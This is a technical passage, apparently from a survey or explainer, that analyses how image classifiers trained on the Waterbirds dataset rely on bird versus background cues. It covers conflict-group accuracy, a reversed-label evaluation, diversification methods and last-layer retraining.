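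There are only two possible answers, so every wrong answer on a conflict image matches the background, even if the network was choosing at random. Comparing error rates for the same kind of bird on different backgrounds helps show whether errors follow the background, because random errors would be about equally common on both. For example, the B-cos network of Rao and colleagues misclassified 0.6% of landbirds on land as waterbirds, but 62.8% of landbirds on water.

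Changing the background from land to water raised the share of "waterbird" predictions by 62 points for landbirds and 53 points for waterbirds. Changing the bird from a landbird to a waterbird raised it by 43 points on land and 34 points on water. So this network used both cues but relied more on the background.

Conflict images might also be harder to classify, for instance if a brown seabird is difficult to see against tree trunks. Pasting alone can't explain the gap, because the matched test images are composites too. The best evidence that conflict images are not too hard is that Roder and Schweighofer reached about 92% on the worst group with a ResNet-50 and a training set that originally had no conflict images. So images that are too difficult for this kind of network can explain at most a small part of the errors under standard training.

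If these assumptions hold, the accuracy on a conflict group has a fairly clear meaning:

- Near 0%, the answer almost always goes against the bird. If the other conflict group is also near 0%, the network follows the background. If the other group is near 100%, the network favours one class whenever the cues disagree, like the last two rules in the first table.
- Near 50%, the matched groups matter. If they are near 100%, the two cues have roughly equal influence, and each decides about half of the conflict images. If they are near 50% too, the network is guessing.
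- Near 100% in both conflict groups, the bird decides the answer when the cues disagree. The background may still have some influence. In the linear example above, accuracy on conflict images is 100% as soon as p is larger than q, however small the difference.

Worst-group accuracy alone can't separate these cases, since it is 0% for three of the four rules in the table.

### Learning several rules and choosing later

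When several rules fit the training data, one response is to learn more than one and choose between them afterwards. Training several networks in the usual way is not enough, because they tend to learn the same easy cue. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% on the worst group, and using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%.

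Their own method, DivDis, trains one network with two output layers, called heads. Both heads have to fit the training labels. They also make predictions on unlabelled images from the target distribution, and training reduces the mutual information between those predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. A further, optional term keeps each head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image:

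Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

This suits Waterbirds well because the background reveals almost nothing about the bird in the standard validation images, which Lee and colleagues used without their labels. A head that predicts from the bird and one that predicts from the background would have almost no mutual information on those images. To choose between the heads, DivDis uses the labels of the 16 images on which they disagree most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Even with four labels, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

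However, the comparison with standard training is uneven. Half of the validation images are conflict images, which DivDis uses without labels during training. The images it later selects for labeling are also likely to be conflict images.

Pagliardini and colleagues train two separate models in sequence with a method called D-BAT. The first gets standard training. The second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images, for which it has this penalty:

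−log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0))

Here pᵢ(c) is the probability that model i gives to class c. The penalty is zero when the models confidently predict opposite classes. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if two binary features predict the label equally well and the first model uses one, the second will learn the other. Suppose the first model classifies Waterbirds images by background. It labels a landbird on water "waterbird" and a waterbird on land "landbird", so the second model has to give the opposite label in each case. Only the bird rule does this and also fits the training images, where bird and background match.

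The proof assumes that all the unlabelled images are conflict images. If half are matched, as in the Waterbirds validation set, the penalty also pushes the second model to disagree with the first on matched images, where the training labels require them to agree. DivDis has the opposite weakness. On a set of only conflict images, a bird head and a background head always give opposite answers, so each answer determines the other and their mutual information, which DivDis minimises, is high. Pagliardini and colleagues criticise DivDis for this, using a toy problem with only conflict images. Lee and colleagues point out that two models can disagree everywhere while using the same feature, if one reverses the other's answers. Which measure works better depends on the mix of unlabelled images.

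D-BAT has no reported result on Waterbirds-100. On the 95% version it raised test accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%. Its tests with a perfect spurious cue used simpler images, such as digits whose colour always matched their shape in training. D-BAT raised accuracy at naming these digits from 12.3% to 90.2%. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that poorly chosen unlabelled images can create a new shortcut, because the second model may learn to detect which images are unlabelled and disagree with the first model only on those.

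### Supplying the missing information directly

Newer methods train the network more explicitly to ignore the background. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) adds pairs of images that show the same bird on land and on water. Each training step first updates the network to bring its internal representations of the two images closer together, then makes an ordinary update on the training labels. If the network still classifies the two images differently in too many pairs, the algorithm shrinks the ordinary update so that the pair-based update dominates. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for standard training. It was 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208.

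Every pair contains a conflict image, so this method puts counterexamples back into training, but it seems to use them efficiently. Petryk and colleagues reached only about 73% with standard training on Waterbirds-95, which has 240 conflict images.

The background-swapping method of Roder and Schweighofer makes counterexamples automatically. People mark which patches of 287 training images show the bird, and a second network learns from these labels to find the bird in the rest. The method then cuts out each bird, fills the hole it leaves, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training. Simple fills based on the image's own pixels, such as its average colour, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points, so the fill doesn't have to be realistic. Accurate patch labels matter more. Accuracy fell sharply when the labels missed the edges of the bird, but only slightly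 when they included some background.

Păduraru and colleagues use words instead of new images. They look for words that match one class much better than the other in a linear classifier on CLIP features, and a language model removes those that refer to birds. A penalty then pushes the classifier to match the remaining words, such as "forest", "bamboo" and "lake", equally well to both classes. This raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 57.9%, while the same penalty with randomly chosen words that do not refer to birds reached 46.6%. The gain is smaller than with pairs or swapped backgrounds, but the method doesn't need conflict images or the bird's location.

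## The reversed setting and what the gap between the two scores measures

In the reversed setting, a classifier trained on Waterbirds-100 has to name the background instead of the bird. This requires no new training data, because bird and background always agree in the training set, so the labels "waterbird" and "landbird" divide the images exactly as "water" and "land" would. The network only learns to answer 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and the experimenter decides what the numbers mean.

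| Group | Training label | Correct answer, conventional setting | Correct answer, reversed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, landbird on land | 0 | 0 (landbird) | 0 (land) |
| G2, landbird on water | no training images | 0 (landbird) | 1 (water) |
| G3, waterbird on land | no training images | 1 (waterbird) | 0 (land) |
| G4, waterbird on water | 1 | 1 (waterbird) | 1 (water) |

The reversed setting changes only the correct answers for the conflict groups, which appear only at evaluation. A network that answers 1 for a woodpecker over a lake is wrong in the conventional setting and right in the reversed one.

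This relabelling works because the class labels are only numbers. Zero-shot CLIP classifies images using written descriptions of the classes, so to classify backgrounds it needs new descriptions, which make it a different classifier.

Petryk and colleagues introduced the setting in February 2022 to test their method of steering a network with words, which uses a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" to estimate which part of each training image matters. They wanted to know whether a phrase about landscapes would produce a background classifier from the same training set, so they changed only the labels of the validation and test images. The reversed task is a useful control for any such method because one that always pushed networks towards the most prominent object would do well at naming birds but badly at naming backgrounds.

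Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar task two months later under the name "inverted Waterbirds". They were apparently unaware of the earlier experiment, since they wrote that prior work had not considered this task. The names "conventional setting" and "reversed setting" come from Rao and colleagues. They also published a table of the accuracy on all four groups in both settings, from which readers can work out exactly how the two scores are related.

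### Which cue is spurious depends on the task

The reversed task uses the same images, but the background becomes the correct answer and the bird becomes the spurious cue. In statistics, a correlation is usually called spurious if neither variable causes the other, for instance because a third variable causes both. This is true of bird and background in Waterbirds, where the script that pastes the images creates the correlation. The definition applies equally in both directions, so it doesn't determine which cue a classifier should ignore.

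In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) studied 65 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Instead, researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it could cause harm. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is undesirable depends on the developer's intentions and isn't a fixed statistical property.

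The reversed setting changes only the intended task, from classifying the bird to classifying the background, so it isolates the effect of the first criterion. The bird is now the irrelevant feature. The criteria can also conflict. A birdwatcher who sees a shape far out at sea will reasonably guess that it's a seabird, so using the background isn't always a mistake by the standard of what a person would do.

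A training method that treats the background as a nuisance in general can produce a network that scores high in the conventional setting but is useless for naming backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) altered CLIP's image encoder so that its representation of a bird would not depend on the background. The altered encoder classified birds better, but its ability to classify scenes in photographs from Places collapsed. The researchers had expected this, because the method removes the information needed to classify scenes.

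### Scoring one network twice

Suppose one network labels the whole test set, and an experimenter scores its answers with both the conventional key and the reversed key. Let a₁ to a₄ be the network's accuracies on the four groups under the conventional key.

On G1 and G4 the two keys are the same, so the accuracies are too. On the conflict groups, G2 and G3, the keys are opposite. There are only two possible answers, so every answer that is wrong under one key is right under the other, and the reversed accuracies are 1 − a₂ and 1 − a₃.

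Overall accuracy weights each group by its share w of the test set. When the conventional score is subtracted from the reversed score, G1 and G4 cancel out, which leaves

reversed − conventional = w₂(1 − 2a₂) + w₃(1 − 2a₃)

The unguided B-cos network of Rao and colleagues gives a way to check this. G2 makes up 38.9% of the test set and G3 makes up 11.1%. The network's conventional accuracies on them are 37.2% and 43.4%, so the formula gives

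0.389 × (1 − 0.744) + 0.111 × (1 − 0.868) = 0.114

or 11.4 percentage points. The network's overall accuracy in the conventional setting is 68.7%, so it should score 80.1% in the reversed setting, which is the published figure. The formula also reproduces the published scores of the other two unguided networks.

| Network without guidance | G2, conventional | G3, conventional | Overall, conventional | Overall, reversed | Gap |
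|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% | 80.1% | 11.4 |
| 𝒳-DNN | 39.8% | 38.6% | 69.1% | 79.6% | 10.5 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% | 78.1% | 7.3 |

Rao and colleagues write that they trained models on two tasks, but for the unguided networks, both sets of results must come from the same predictions or from identical training runs. For all three networks, the reversed accuracies on G2 and G3 are exactly 100% minus the conventional ones. The spreads between runs also match. For B-cos, they are 0.2 points on G2 and 2.4 on G3 in both settings.

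These networks' poor accuracy at naming birds and better accuracy at naming backgrounds are therefore a single finding. Anyone who has an unguided network's four conventional accuracies can calculate every reversed score without running the network again, so the reversed scores add no new evidence. They become informative when the experimenter changes something between the two settings, for example by guiding one network towards the bird and another towards the background.

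The same relation puts a ceiling on how well one network can do in both settings. Per-group accuracy gives each of the four groups a weight of one quarter, so the two scores add up to

½ + (a₁ + a₄)/2

The sum can't exceed 150%, and it reaches 150% only if the network classifies every matched image correctly. The ceiling for overall accuracy is also 150%, because conflict images make up exactly half of the test set. The ceiling for worst-group accuracy is 100%, because the conventional score can't be higher than a₂ and the reversed score can't be higher than 1 − a₂.

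*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general test of this kind, named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. Scimeca and colleagues train networks on images in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, always agree. In the test images the cues vary independently, and each cue in turn supplies the correct answers for the same images. They prove that if a network follows one cue perfectly, its accuracy on every other cue is 1/L, where L is the number of classes. For Waterbirds, which has two classes, that means 100% in one setting and 50% in the other.

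In their experiments with simple coloured shapes and three classes, the networks' preferences were close to this extreme. All three architectures named the colour with nearly 100% accuracy, and two of them were about 33% accurate on the other cues, as the proof predicts. The networks in the table above are much less extreme. A network that followed only the background would have a gap of 50 points, more than four times the largest gap in the table.

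### Preference for a cue and lean towards a class

The gap in overall accuracy reflects both which cue a network tends to follow when bird and background disagree and whether it tends to predict "water" or "land" in such cases, whichever cue indicates that label.

For the first property, compare how often the network follows each cue on conflict images, giving G2 and G3 equal weight. It follows the background in a share 1 − a₂ of G2 and 1 − a₃ of G3, and follows the bird in the rest. The difference between the two averages is

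preference for the background = 1 − (a₂ + a₃)

The gap between the two scores is +1 for a network that always follows the background, −1 for one that always follows the bird, and 0 for one that follows each equally often.

For the second property, compare how often the network gives each answer. On G2 it answers 1 ("waterbird" or "water") when it follows the background, and on G3 it does so when it follows the bird. The average share of 1s minus the average share of 0s is

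lean towards "water" = a₃ − a₂

A lean can come from a constant term in the classifier's score. In the previous section's linear example, the score was w₁·p·y + w₂·q·a, with y for the bird and a for the background. Real classifiers usually add a constant c, which makes the score (w₂q − w₁p) + c on G2 and −(w₂q − w₁p) + c on G3. The bracketed term is the difference in strength between the cues, and it pushes the two groups towards opposite answers, while c pushes both towards the same answer. If c is larger in magnitude than the bracketed term, the network gives the same answer in both conflict groups, even if the cues differ in strength.

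These are the two quantities for the unguided networks, in percentage points. They are calculated here from the group accuracies that Rao and colleagues published and do not appear in their paper.

| Network without guidance | Preference for the background | Lean towards "water" | Gap in overall accuracy | Gap in per-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 19.4 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| 𝒳-DNN | 21.6 | −1.2 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
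| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 14.1 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 differs most from the other two. It predicts "water" for 60.4% of landbirds on water, where the background is the water cue, and for 53.7% of waterbirds on land, where the bird is the water cue. It therefore predicts "water" for most images in both conflict groups, and follows the background only slightly more often than the bird. This preference for "water" is unexpected because 77% of the training images have the other label, and an uncertain network might be expected to favour the more common class.

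The gap in overall accuracy hides this difference. Rewriting the formula in terms of the two quantities gives

gap = (w₂ + w₃) · preference + (w₂ − w₃) · lean

which for this test set is 0.5 times the preference plus 0.278 times the lean. The lean matters because there are 2,255 landbirds on water and only 642 waterbirds on land. A network that tends to answer "water" is right about most conflict images in the reversed setting and wrong about most of them in the conventional one. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the lean contributes 3.9 of the 7.3 points, more than the preference does.

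In an extreme case, the gap can be large without any preference. One of the four rules in the previous section outputs "waterbird" if the bird is a waterbird or the background is water. It treats the two cues alike, so its preference is zero. In the conventional setting, it gets all of G2 wrong and all of G3 right, and its overall accuracy is 61.1%. In the reversed setting, it gets all of G2 right and all of G3 wrong, and its accuracy is 88.9%. The gap of almost 28 points comes entirely from the lean and is more than twice as large as any in the table.

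Per-group accuracy avoids the problem because it gives G2 and G3 equal weights, so the lean cancels out and the gap is exactly half the preference. To measure reliance on the background, it is therefore better to calculate the gap between the settings from per-group accuracy, or to report a₂ and a₃ so that readers can calculate it.

The choice of average changes the order of the networks. B-cos has the largest gap in overall accuracy, but 𝒳-DNN has the strongest preference for the background. Their preferences differ by 2.2 points, which is too little to mean much, since each result is an average over two runs and accuracy on G3 varied by about 2.5 points. The ordinary ResNet-50's preference is 13 to 15 points lower than theirs, well outside that variation, although two runs per network is very few.

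### Preference as a difference between two effects

We can also calculate the preference by subtracting the bird's effect on the answers from the background's. In the B-cos results from the previous section, changing the background shifted the share of "waterbird" answers by 57.7 points on average, and changing the bird shifted it by 38.3. The difference is 19.4 points, the same as the preference in the table, because the two calculations are algebraically equivalent. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the effects are 51.9 points for the background and 45.2 for the bird.

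Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use nearly the same quantity to measure how far a model relies on a shortcut, meaning a cue that is easy to use but less reliable than the intended one. Their formula is

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(sᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(cᵢ)| )

Here ŷᵢ is the model's decision on test item i, sᵢ is the value of the shortcut cue and cᵢ is the value of the intended cue. If decisions are coded as 0 and 1 and the four groups are equally large, the first term is the average effect of the background and the second is the average effect of the bird. If both effects are also positive, reliance equals 1 − (a₂ + a₃).

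When a shortcut helps predict the label, a statistically optimal classifier will use it to some extent, so some reliance is not a fault. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the optimal classifier's reliance from a model's reliance and call what remains the shortcut bias. In their artificial data, an optimal classifier treats two equally reliable cues alike, so its reliance is zero. Bird and background are also equally reliable in the Waterbirds-100 training set, so zero is the natural reference point there too. In Waterbirds-95 the bird is the more reliable cue, and an optimal classifier would favour it.

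When reliability can't explain why a model prefers one cue over another, Hermann and colleagues point to availability, which is how easily the model can extract a cue from the image. In one experiment, they trained a small ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label equally well. The network favoured the larger shape, and when the difference in size was large enough, it did so even if that shape was the less reliable cue.

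They also trained a small ResNet to name the bird in images from Waterbirds, with the bird type matching the label 99% of the time. As they made the background a more reliable cue, accuracy rose on matched images and fell on conflict images, by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on conflict images improved when they made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background. So a network's preference for the background depends partly on how the composites are made. A version of Waterbirds-100 with larger birds would probably give smaller gaps with the same networks and training.

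Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little shortcut bias, which seems to conflict with the earlier example, where a linear layer relies on whichever feature is stronger. The difference probably arises because their two cues sometimes disagreed in training, so the data determined how much weight each cue should get. In Waterbirds-100, the cues never disagree in training, so the result depends on the initial weights and how quickly each one grows.

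A preference near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. It could mean that the bird and background influence the network equally, that the network is guessing, or that it relies on something else when the two disagree. Scimeca and colleagues found a similar case with photographs of faces. Their networks classified nearly all the images correctly when age, gender and ethnicity agreed, but none of the three cues was enough to explain that accuracy, and they suspected another, unlabeled cue. With two classes, every answer on a conflict image matches either the bird or the background, so the scores can't reveal a third cue. With three or more classes, some answers would match neither.

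A strong lean also limits how large the measured preference can be. Since a₂ and a₃ both lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of the preference and the lean can't add up to more than 1. A network that labels every conflict image "water" has a measured preference of zero, whatever it has learned about birds and scenes. None of the three networks in the table comes near this limit.

### Two scores that one network could not have produced

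The first published scores for the two settings add up to more than one network could achieve. Petryk and colleagues report that an unguided ResNet-50 has a per-group accuracy of 69.83% in the conventional setting and 86.75% in the reversed setting. These add up to 156.58%, but the maximum for one network is 150%. The worst-group accuracies are 34.31% and 72.90%, which add up to 107.21%, above the maximum of 100%.

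Averaging over runs doesn't explain this. The conventional scores are means over ten runs, and a ceiling that holds for every run also holds for the mean. The reversed scores have no error bars, so they may come from a single run. But a network that scored 86.75% in the reversed setting could score at most 63.25% in the conventional one, 6.58 points below the reported mean. That gap is more than three times the standard deviation of 2.04 points, and no number in a set of ten can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. So the reversed result can't come from any of the ten networks behind the conventional result, at least not as they were when scored.

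The two settings used the same training images and labels, and the paper lists the same number of epochs, batch size and learning rates for both. The most likely remaining difference is the validation set. Petryk and colleagues changed its labels along with those of the test set, and 599 of its 1,199 images are conflict images. They report choosing their settings by validation accuracy, but don't say how they chose which checkpoint (a saved version of the network) to test. If they kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, the conventional labels would have favoured a checkpoint that relied more on the bird, and the reversed labels one that relied more on the background. The two scores would then come from different checkpoints, possibly of the same run.

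This explanation is an inference. Different random seeds could also have contributed, though they probably don't fully explain a difference of more than three standard deviations. The size of the effect is at least plausible. If the networks classified nearly all matched images correctly, the networks behind the conventional score followed the background in about 60% of conflict images, compared with about 74% for those behind the reversed score. The large spread between runs in the conventional setting also suggests that the balance between the two cues shifts easily in this kind of training.

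The published gap of 16.9 points therefore compares scores from different networks and is not the gap of any one network. The networks behind the conventional score would have reached at most 80.17% in the reversed setting, a gap of no more than 10.3 points. A network with the reversed score would have a gap of at least 23.5 points. The published figure thus does not measure how much a typical unguided network prefers the background.

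Using labeled conflict images from the validation set to choose a checkpoint would be a form of leakage. The Waterbirds-100 training data does not show whether the intended task is to classify the bird or the background, but these images do, so choosing a checkpoint with them would give the supposedly unguided network some of that information.

Rao and colleagues remove this possibility by using a matched-only validation set. They trained for 350 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that set. Matched images have the same correct answers in both settings, so the choice of checkpoint can't depend on the task, which is why their unguided scores satisfy the identity to the last decimal. Their guided networks can exceed the ceiling because guidance produces a different network for each setting. The overall accuracies of one pair of guided B-cos networks add up to 154.8%.

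The matched-only validation set can't distinguish a network that follows the bird from one that follows the background, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one checkpoint over another. Chance therefore has more influence on how much the chosen network relies on each cue, and averaging this out takes more than two runs.

Even with the leakage, the two papers suggest that networks with the same architecture can differ in how strongly they prefer the background. Both groups trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same published images. The conventional scores for Petryk and colleagues' networks imply a preference of about 18 to 21 points, assuming the networks got at least 98.5% of matched images right. The figure for Rao and colleagues is 6.7 points. If Petryk and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy at naming birds, this would have lowered their figure, so the real difference may be larger.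 The two groups used different optimisers and learning rates, and only Rao and colleagues used random cropping and flipping. The results don't show which of these matters most.

### Reversing the 95% version

Researchers can also reverse Waterbirds-95, but this is a different experiment because it changes some of the training labels, so they have to train a new network. Of the 240 conflict images in the training set, the 184 landbirds on water move from class 0 to class 1, and the 56 waterbirds on land move from class 1 to class 0. The other 4,555 labels stay the same.

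The changed labels are evidence that the bird is sometimes the wrong cue for the task. A network that relied only on the bird would now misclassify 5% of the training set.

The identity doesn't apply here because each score comes from a network trained for its own task, so both scores can be high. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks for each task on their 95% data and got worst-group accuracies of 73.8% for naming the bird and 77.4% for naming the background. These add up to 151%, whereas the two scores for a single network could add up to at most 100%. The difference between scores from separately trained networks reflects how hard each task is to learn from mostly matched data, not which cue a single network prefers.

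## The difference between having learned a cue and relying on it

The scores in the two settings show which cue a network follows when bird and background disagree. They don't show what it has learned about the other cue. As noted earlier, a network that labels a gull in a forest "landbird" may still recognise the gull. Three claims about the bird are easy to confuse:

- The bird is represented if a simple classifier can recover its type from the network's internal features.
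- The bird is usable if the network's own output names it correctly when no background competes with it.
- The bird is decisive if the output follows it when the background points to the other class.

Accuracy on the conflict groups tests only whether the network follows the bird when the background suggests the other label. A network must represent the bird to do this, but a network with low accuracy may also represent the bird and be able to use it for classification.

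### Removing the background

To test whether a classifier can use the bird, Kirichenko and colleagues placed the test birds on a plain grey background. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of four training sets. In three of them, bird and background matched in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and in the fourth every bird was on grey. The overall accuracies in the table come from the first version of their paper, and the other scores come from the later version.

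| Training images | Ordinary test images, worst group | Ordinary, overall | Grey test images, worst class | Grey, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% matched | 91.9% | 97.3% | 94.7% | 98.1% |
| 95% matched | 73.8% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| 100% matched | 38.4% | 71.5% | 94% | 95% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 82.5% | 95.5% | 98.2% |

As the correlation between bird type and background in training rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than 53 points, while accuracy on images with a grey background changed by about one point. Even the network trained without images in which the bird and background conflicted could still use the bird to classify images.

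The two worst-group scores are not quite comparable, because grey images form only two groups, one for each type of bird, instead of four. But overall accuracy, which doesn't depend on the grouping, also rose, from 71.5% to 95%, when grey replaced the scenery.

The network trained on grey backgrounds could not learn to connect water with waterbirds during this training, yet it scored only 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary images. Unfamiliar scenery can therefore lower accuracy by itself. But it explains little of the 38.4% score, because the network with that score had trained on forests and lakes, and the network trained on a balanced mixture of the same kinds of scene reached 91.9%.

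### The output as a sum of two contributions

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the logits for three versions of each test image: the ordinary composite, the bird on grey, and the scene without the bird. The logits for the bird alone and the scene alone added up to roughly the composite's logit. They call this logit additivity and infer that the network processes the two cues almost independently and adds the results in its last layer. The evidence is a set of scatter plots for one network, with no numerical measure of the fit.

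A network that adds up evidence from the bird and the background can recognise the bird and still give the wrong answer. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. All three birds are waterbirds, and a positive total means the network answers "waterbird". A lake adds 3, a forest subtracts 3, and a grey background adds nothing.

| Waterbird | Bird's contribution | Total on grey | Total on a lake | Total in a forest |
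|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull, close up | +4 | +4 | +7 | +1 |
| Mallard, half hidden | +2 | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| Grebe, far away | +1 | +1 | +4 | −2 |

The network classifies all three birds correctly on a grey background and on the lake, but only one of them in the forest. Each bird contributes evidence for the correct class, but for the other two, the forest contributes more evidence against that class.

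The linear example from earlier, where p and q are the strengths of the bird and background features, behaves the same way. On a conflict image, its score is proportional to (p² − q²)·y, but without a background it is proportional to p²·y, which always has the correct sign. It would score 100% on grey backgrounds and could still score 0% on conflict images.

Grey is itself a background and may favour one class, but such a bias can't explain 94% accuracy on the worse of the two classes in the grey test. If grey added 3 instead of nothing in the invented example, the classifier would still label all waterbirds correctly, but a landbird that contributed −2 would have a total of +1 and get the wrong label. A strong bias towards either class would therefore lower accuracy on the other, which could make a usable cue look unusable.

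### Predicting the background instead

In Kirichenko and colleagues' inverted task, the network has to classify the background, and the matching control is a scene without a bird.

| Training images | Ordinary test images, worst group | Ordinary, overall | Background only, worst class | Background only, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% matched | 93.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| 95% matched | 77.4% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 95.7% |
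| 100% matched | 36.1% | 77.5% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Scenes without birds | 91.8% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a network trained to predict the background relies on the bird, contrary to the common suggestion that networks are biased towards backgrounds. In the first version of their paper, they called the results of the two tasks "fairly symmetric" and wrote that networks seem to treat the two cues equally.

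In the 100% case, though, the two tasks differ only in the scoring, and the published scores are consistent with a single network scored twice. Worst-group accuracies of 38.4% and 36.1% would then mean that this network classified the bird correctly in 38.4% of one conflict group and 63.9% of the other. If the 38.4% is for landbirds on water and accuracy on the matched groups is 99%, these figures reproduce both overall accuracies, 71.5% and 77.5%. The opposite assignment would require more than 100% accuracy on matched images.

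On this reading, the network's preference for the background is −2.3 points, so it follows the bird slightly more often. Its bias towards "water" is 25.5 points. Both worst-group scores fall below 50% because the network classifies more than 60% of each conflict group as "water", not because it follows the wrong cue much more often than the right one in each task.

Kirichenko and colleagues report no bird-only scores for the inverted task. For the 100% case, the grey test supplies them, because the output that means "waterbird" in one task means "water" in the other. Either cue alone can determine the output. A bird on grey produced the matching output at least 94% of the time for each type of bird, and the background alone did so at least 92.7% of the time for each type of scene.

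The last rows of the two tables are less symmetric. The network trained on empty scenes scored 91.8% on the worst group when birds were added, whereas the network trained on birds against grey fell to 75.2% when scenery was added. An unfamiliar bird interferes little with recognising a scene, perhaps because it covers less of the image than the background does.

These results are evidence against a general bias towards backgrounds, but they don't show that networks usually rely on both cues equally. The unguided networks of Rao and colleagues all relied more on the background. The balance also depends on the images. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on nine broad ImageNet classes, the object was clearly the stronger cue. The network classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds and 86% on randomly chosen ones.

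### Retraining only the last layer

A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features, and its last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. If the features contain good information about the bird and the problem is only how the last layer weighs it, then new weights should be enough to fix the errors. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, does this in four steps:

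1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer, and compute the features of a small set of images in which all four groups are equally large.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The small set must contain conflict images. In the linear example, matched images determine only the sum w₁p + w₂q. On a conflict image the score depends on w₁p − w₂q, so a set with both kinds of image determines each weight separately. If the groups are equally large, the background carries no information about the bird, so the best weight for the background is zero. This is why the method did so badly when Roder and Schweighofer tried it without conflict images.

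With about 500 balanced validation images, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95 from 74.9% to 92.9%. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the features without any conflict images and used balanced subsets of the original training set only for the last layer. The smallest group in that training set has 56 images, so each subset would have had 224 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%.

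The few balanced validation images could hardly have taught the network to recognise birds. Training all the layers from scratch on them gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%. The information about the bird must therefore already have been in the features.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare training methods. On Waterbirds-95, standard training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, standard training scored 91.1% and group DRO about 90%. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from better last-layer weights, not better features. The features also retained information about the background, since a last layer fitted to predict the background reached about 91% on the worst group.

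The new last layer can still use the background if its weights are not quite right. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### When the complex cue is hard to recover

Some complex cues are much harder to recover than the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also studied Dominoes, a set of images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a more complex picture in the bottom half. The bottom half determines the label, and the top digit is the spurious cue. They trained a small ResNet from random parameters on images in which the top digit always matched the label.

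Worst-group accuracy was 0% both on ordinary test images and when black replaced the top digit. The second result is ambiguous because a blank half may favour the class with the digit 1, which has fewer white pixels than 0. Retraining the last layer avoids this problem because it tests directly whether the features contain the complex cue. The next table compares the results from the first version by Kirichenko and colleagues with those for a network trained only on the top digits.

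| Bottom half | Last layer retrained, features from full images | Last layer retrained, features from top digits only | Network trained and tested on the bottom half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, 7 or 9 | 99% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Coat or dress | 90% | 92.1% | 97% |
| Car or truck | 62% | 61.4% | 90% |

After retraining, accuracy on cars and trucks was little better than chance. Accuracy on coats and dresses was much higher, but no higher than with features learned without needing to use the clothing. Only the results for the digits 7 and 9 are evidence that the network learned about the complex cue from the fully correlated images. Successful retraining therefore shows that a cue is represented, but not where the representation came from.

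### What pretraining contributes

This matters for Waterbirds because the networks had trained on ImageNet, which contains many bird photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources by leaving out one at a time:

| Features trained on | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds-95 | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds-95 only | 6.9% | 53.9% |
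| ImageNet only | no Waterbirds output | 88.7% |

A new last layer could barely recover the bird from features trained on Waterbirds alone. Features trained on ImageNet alone were almost as good as those trained on both datasets. The first version of the paper reported 50.5% for ImageNet alone, which made training on Waterbirds seem essential. The later version still states that ImageNet features work much less well than the full method, but the revised gap on Waterbirds is only about four points.

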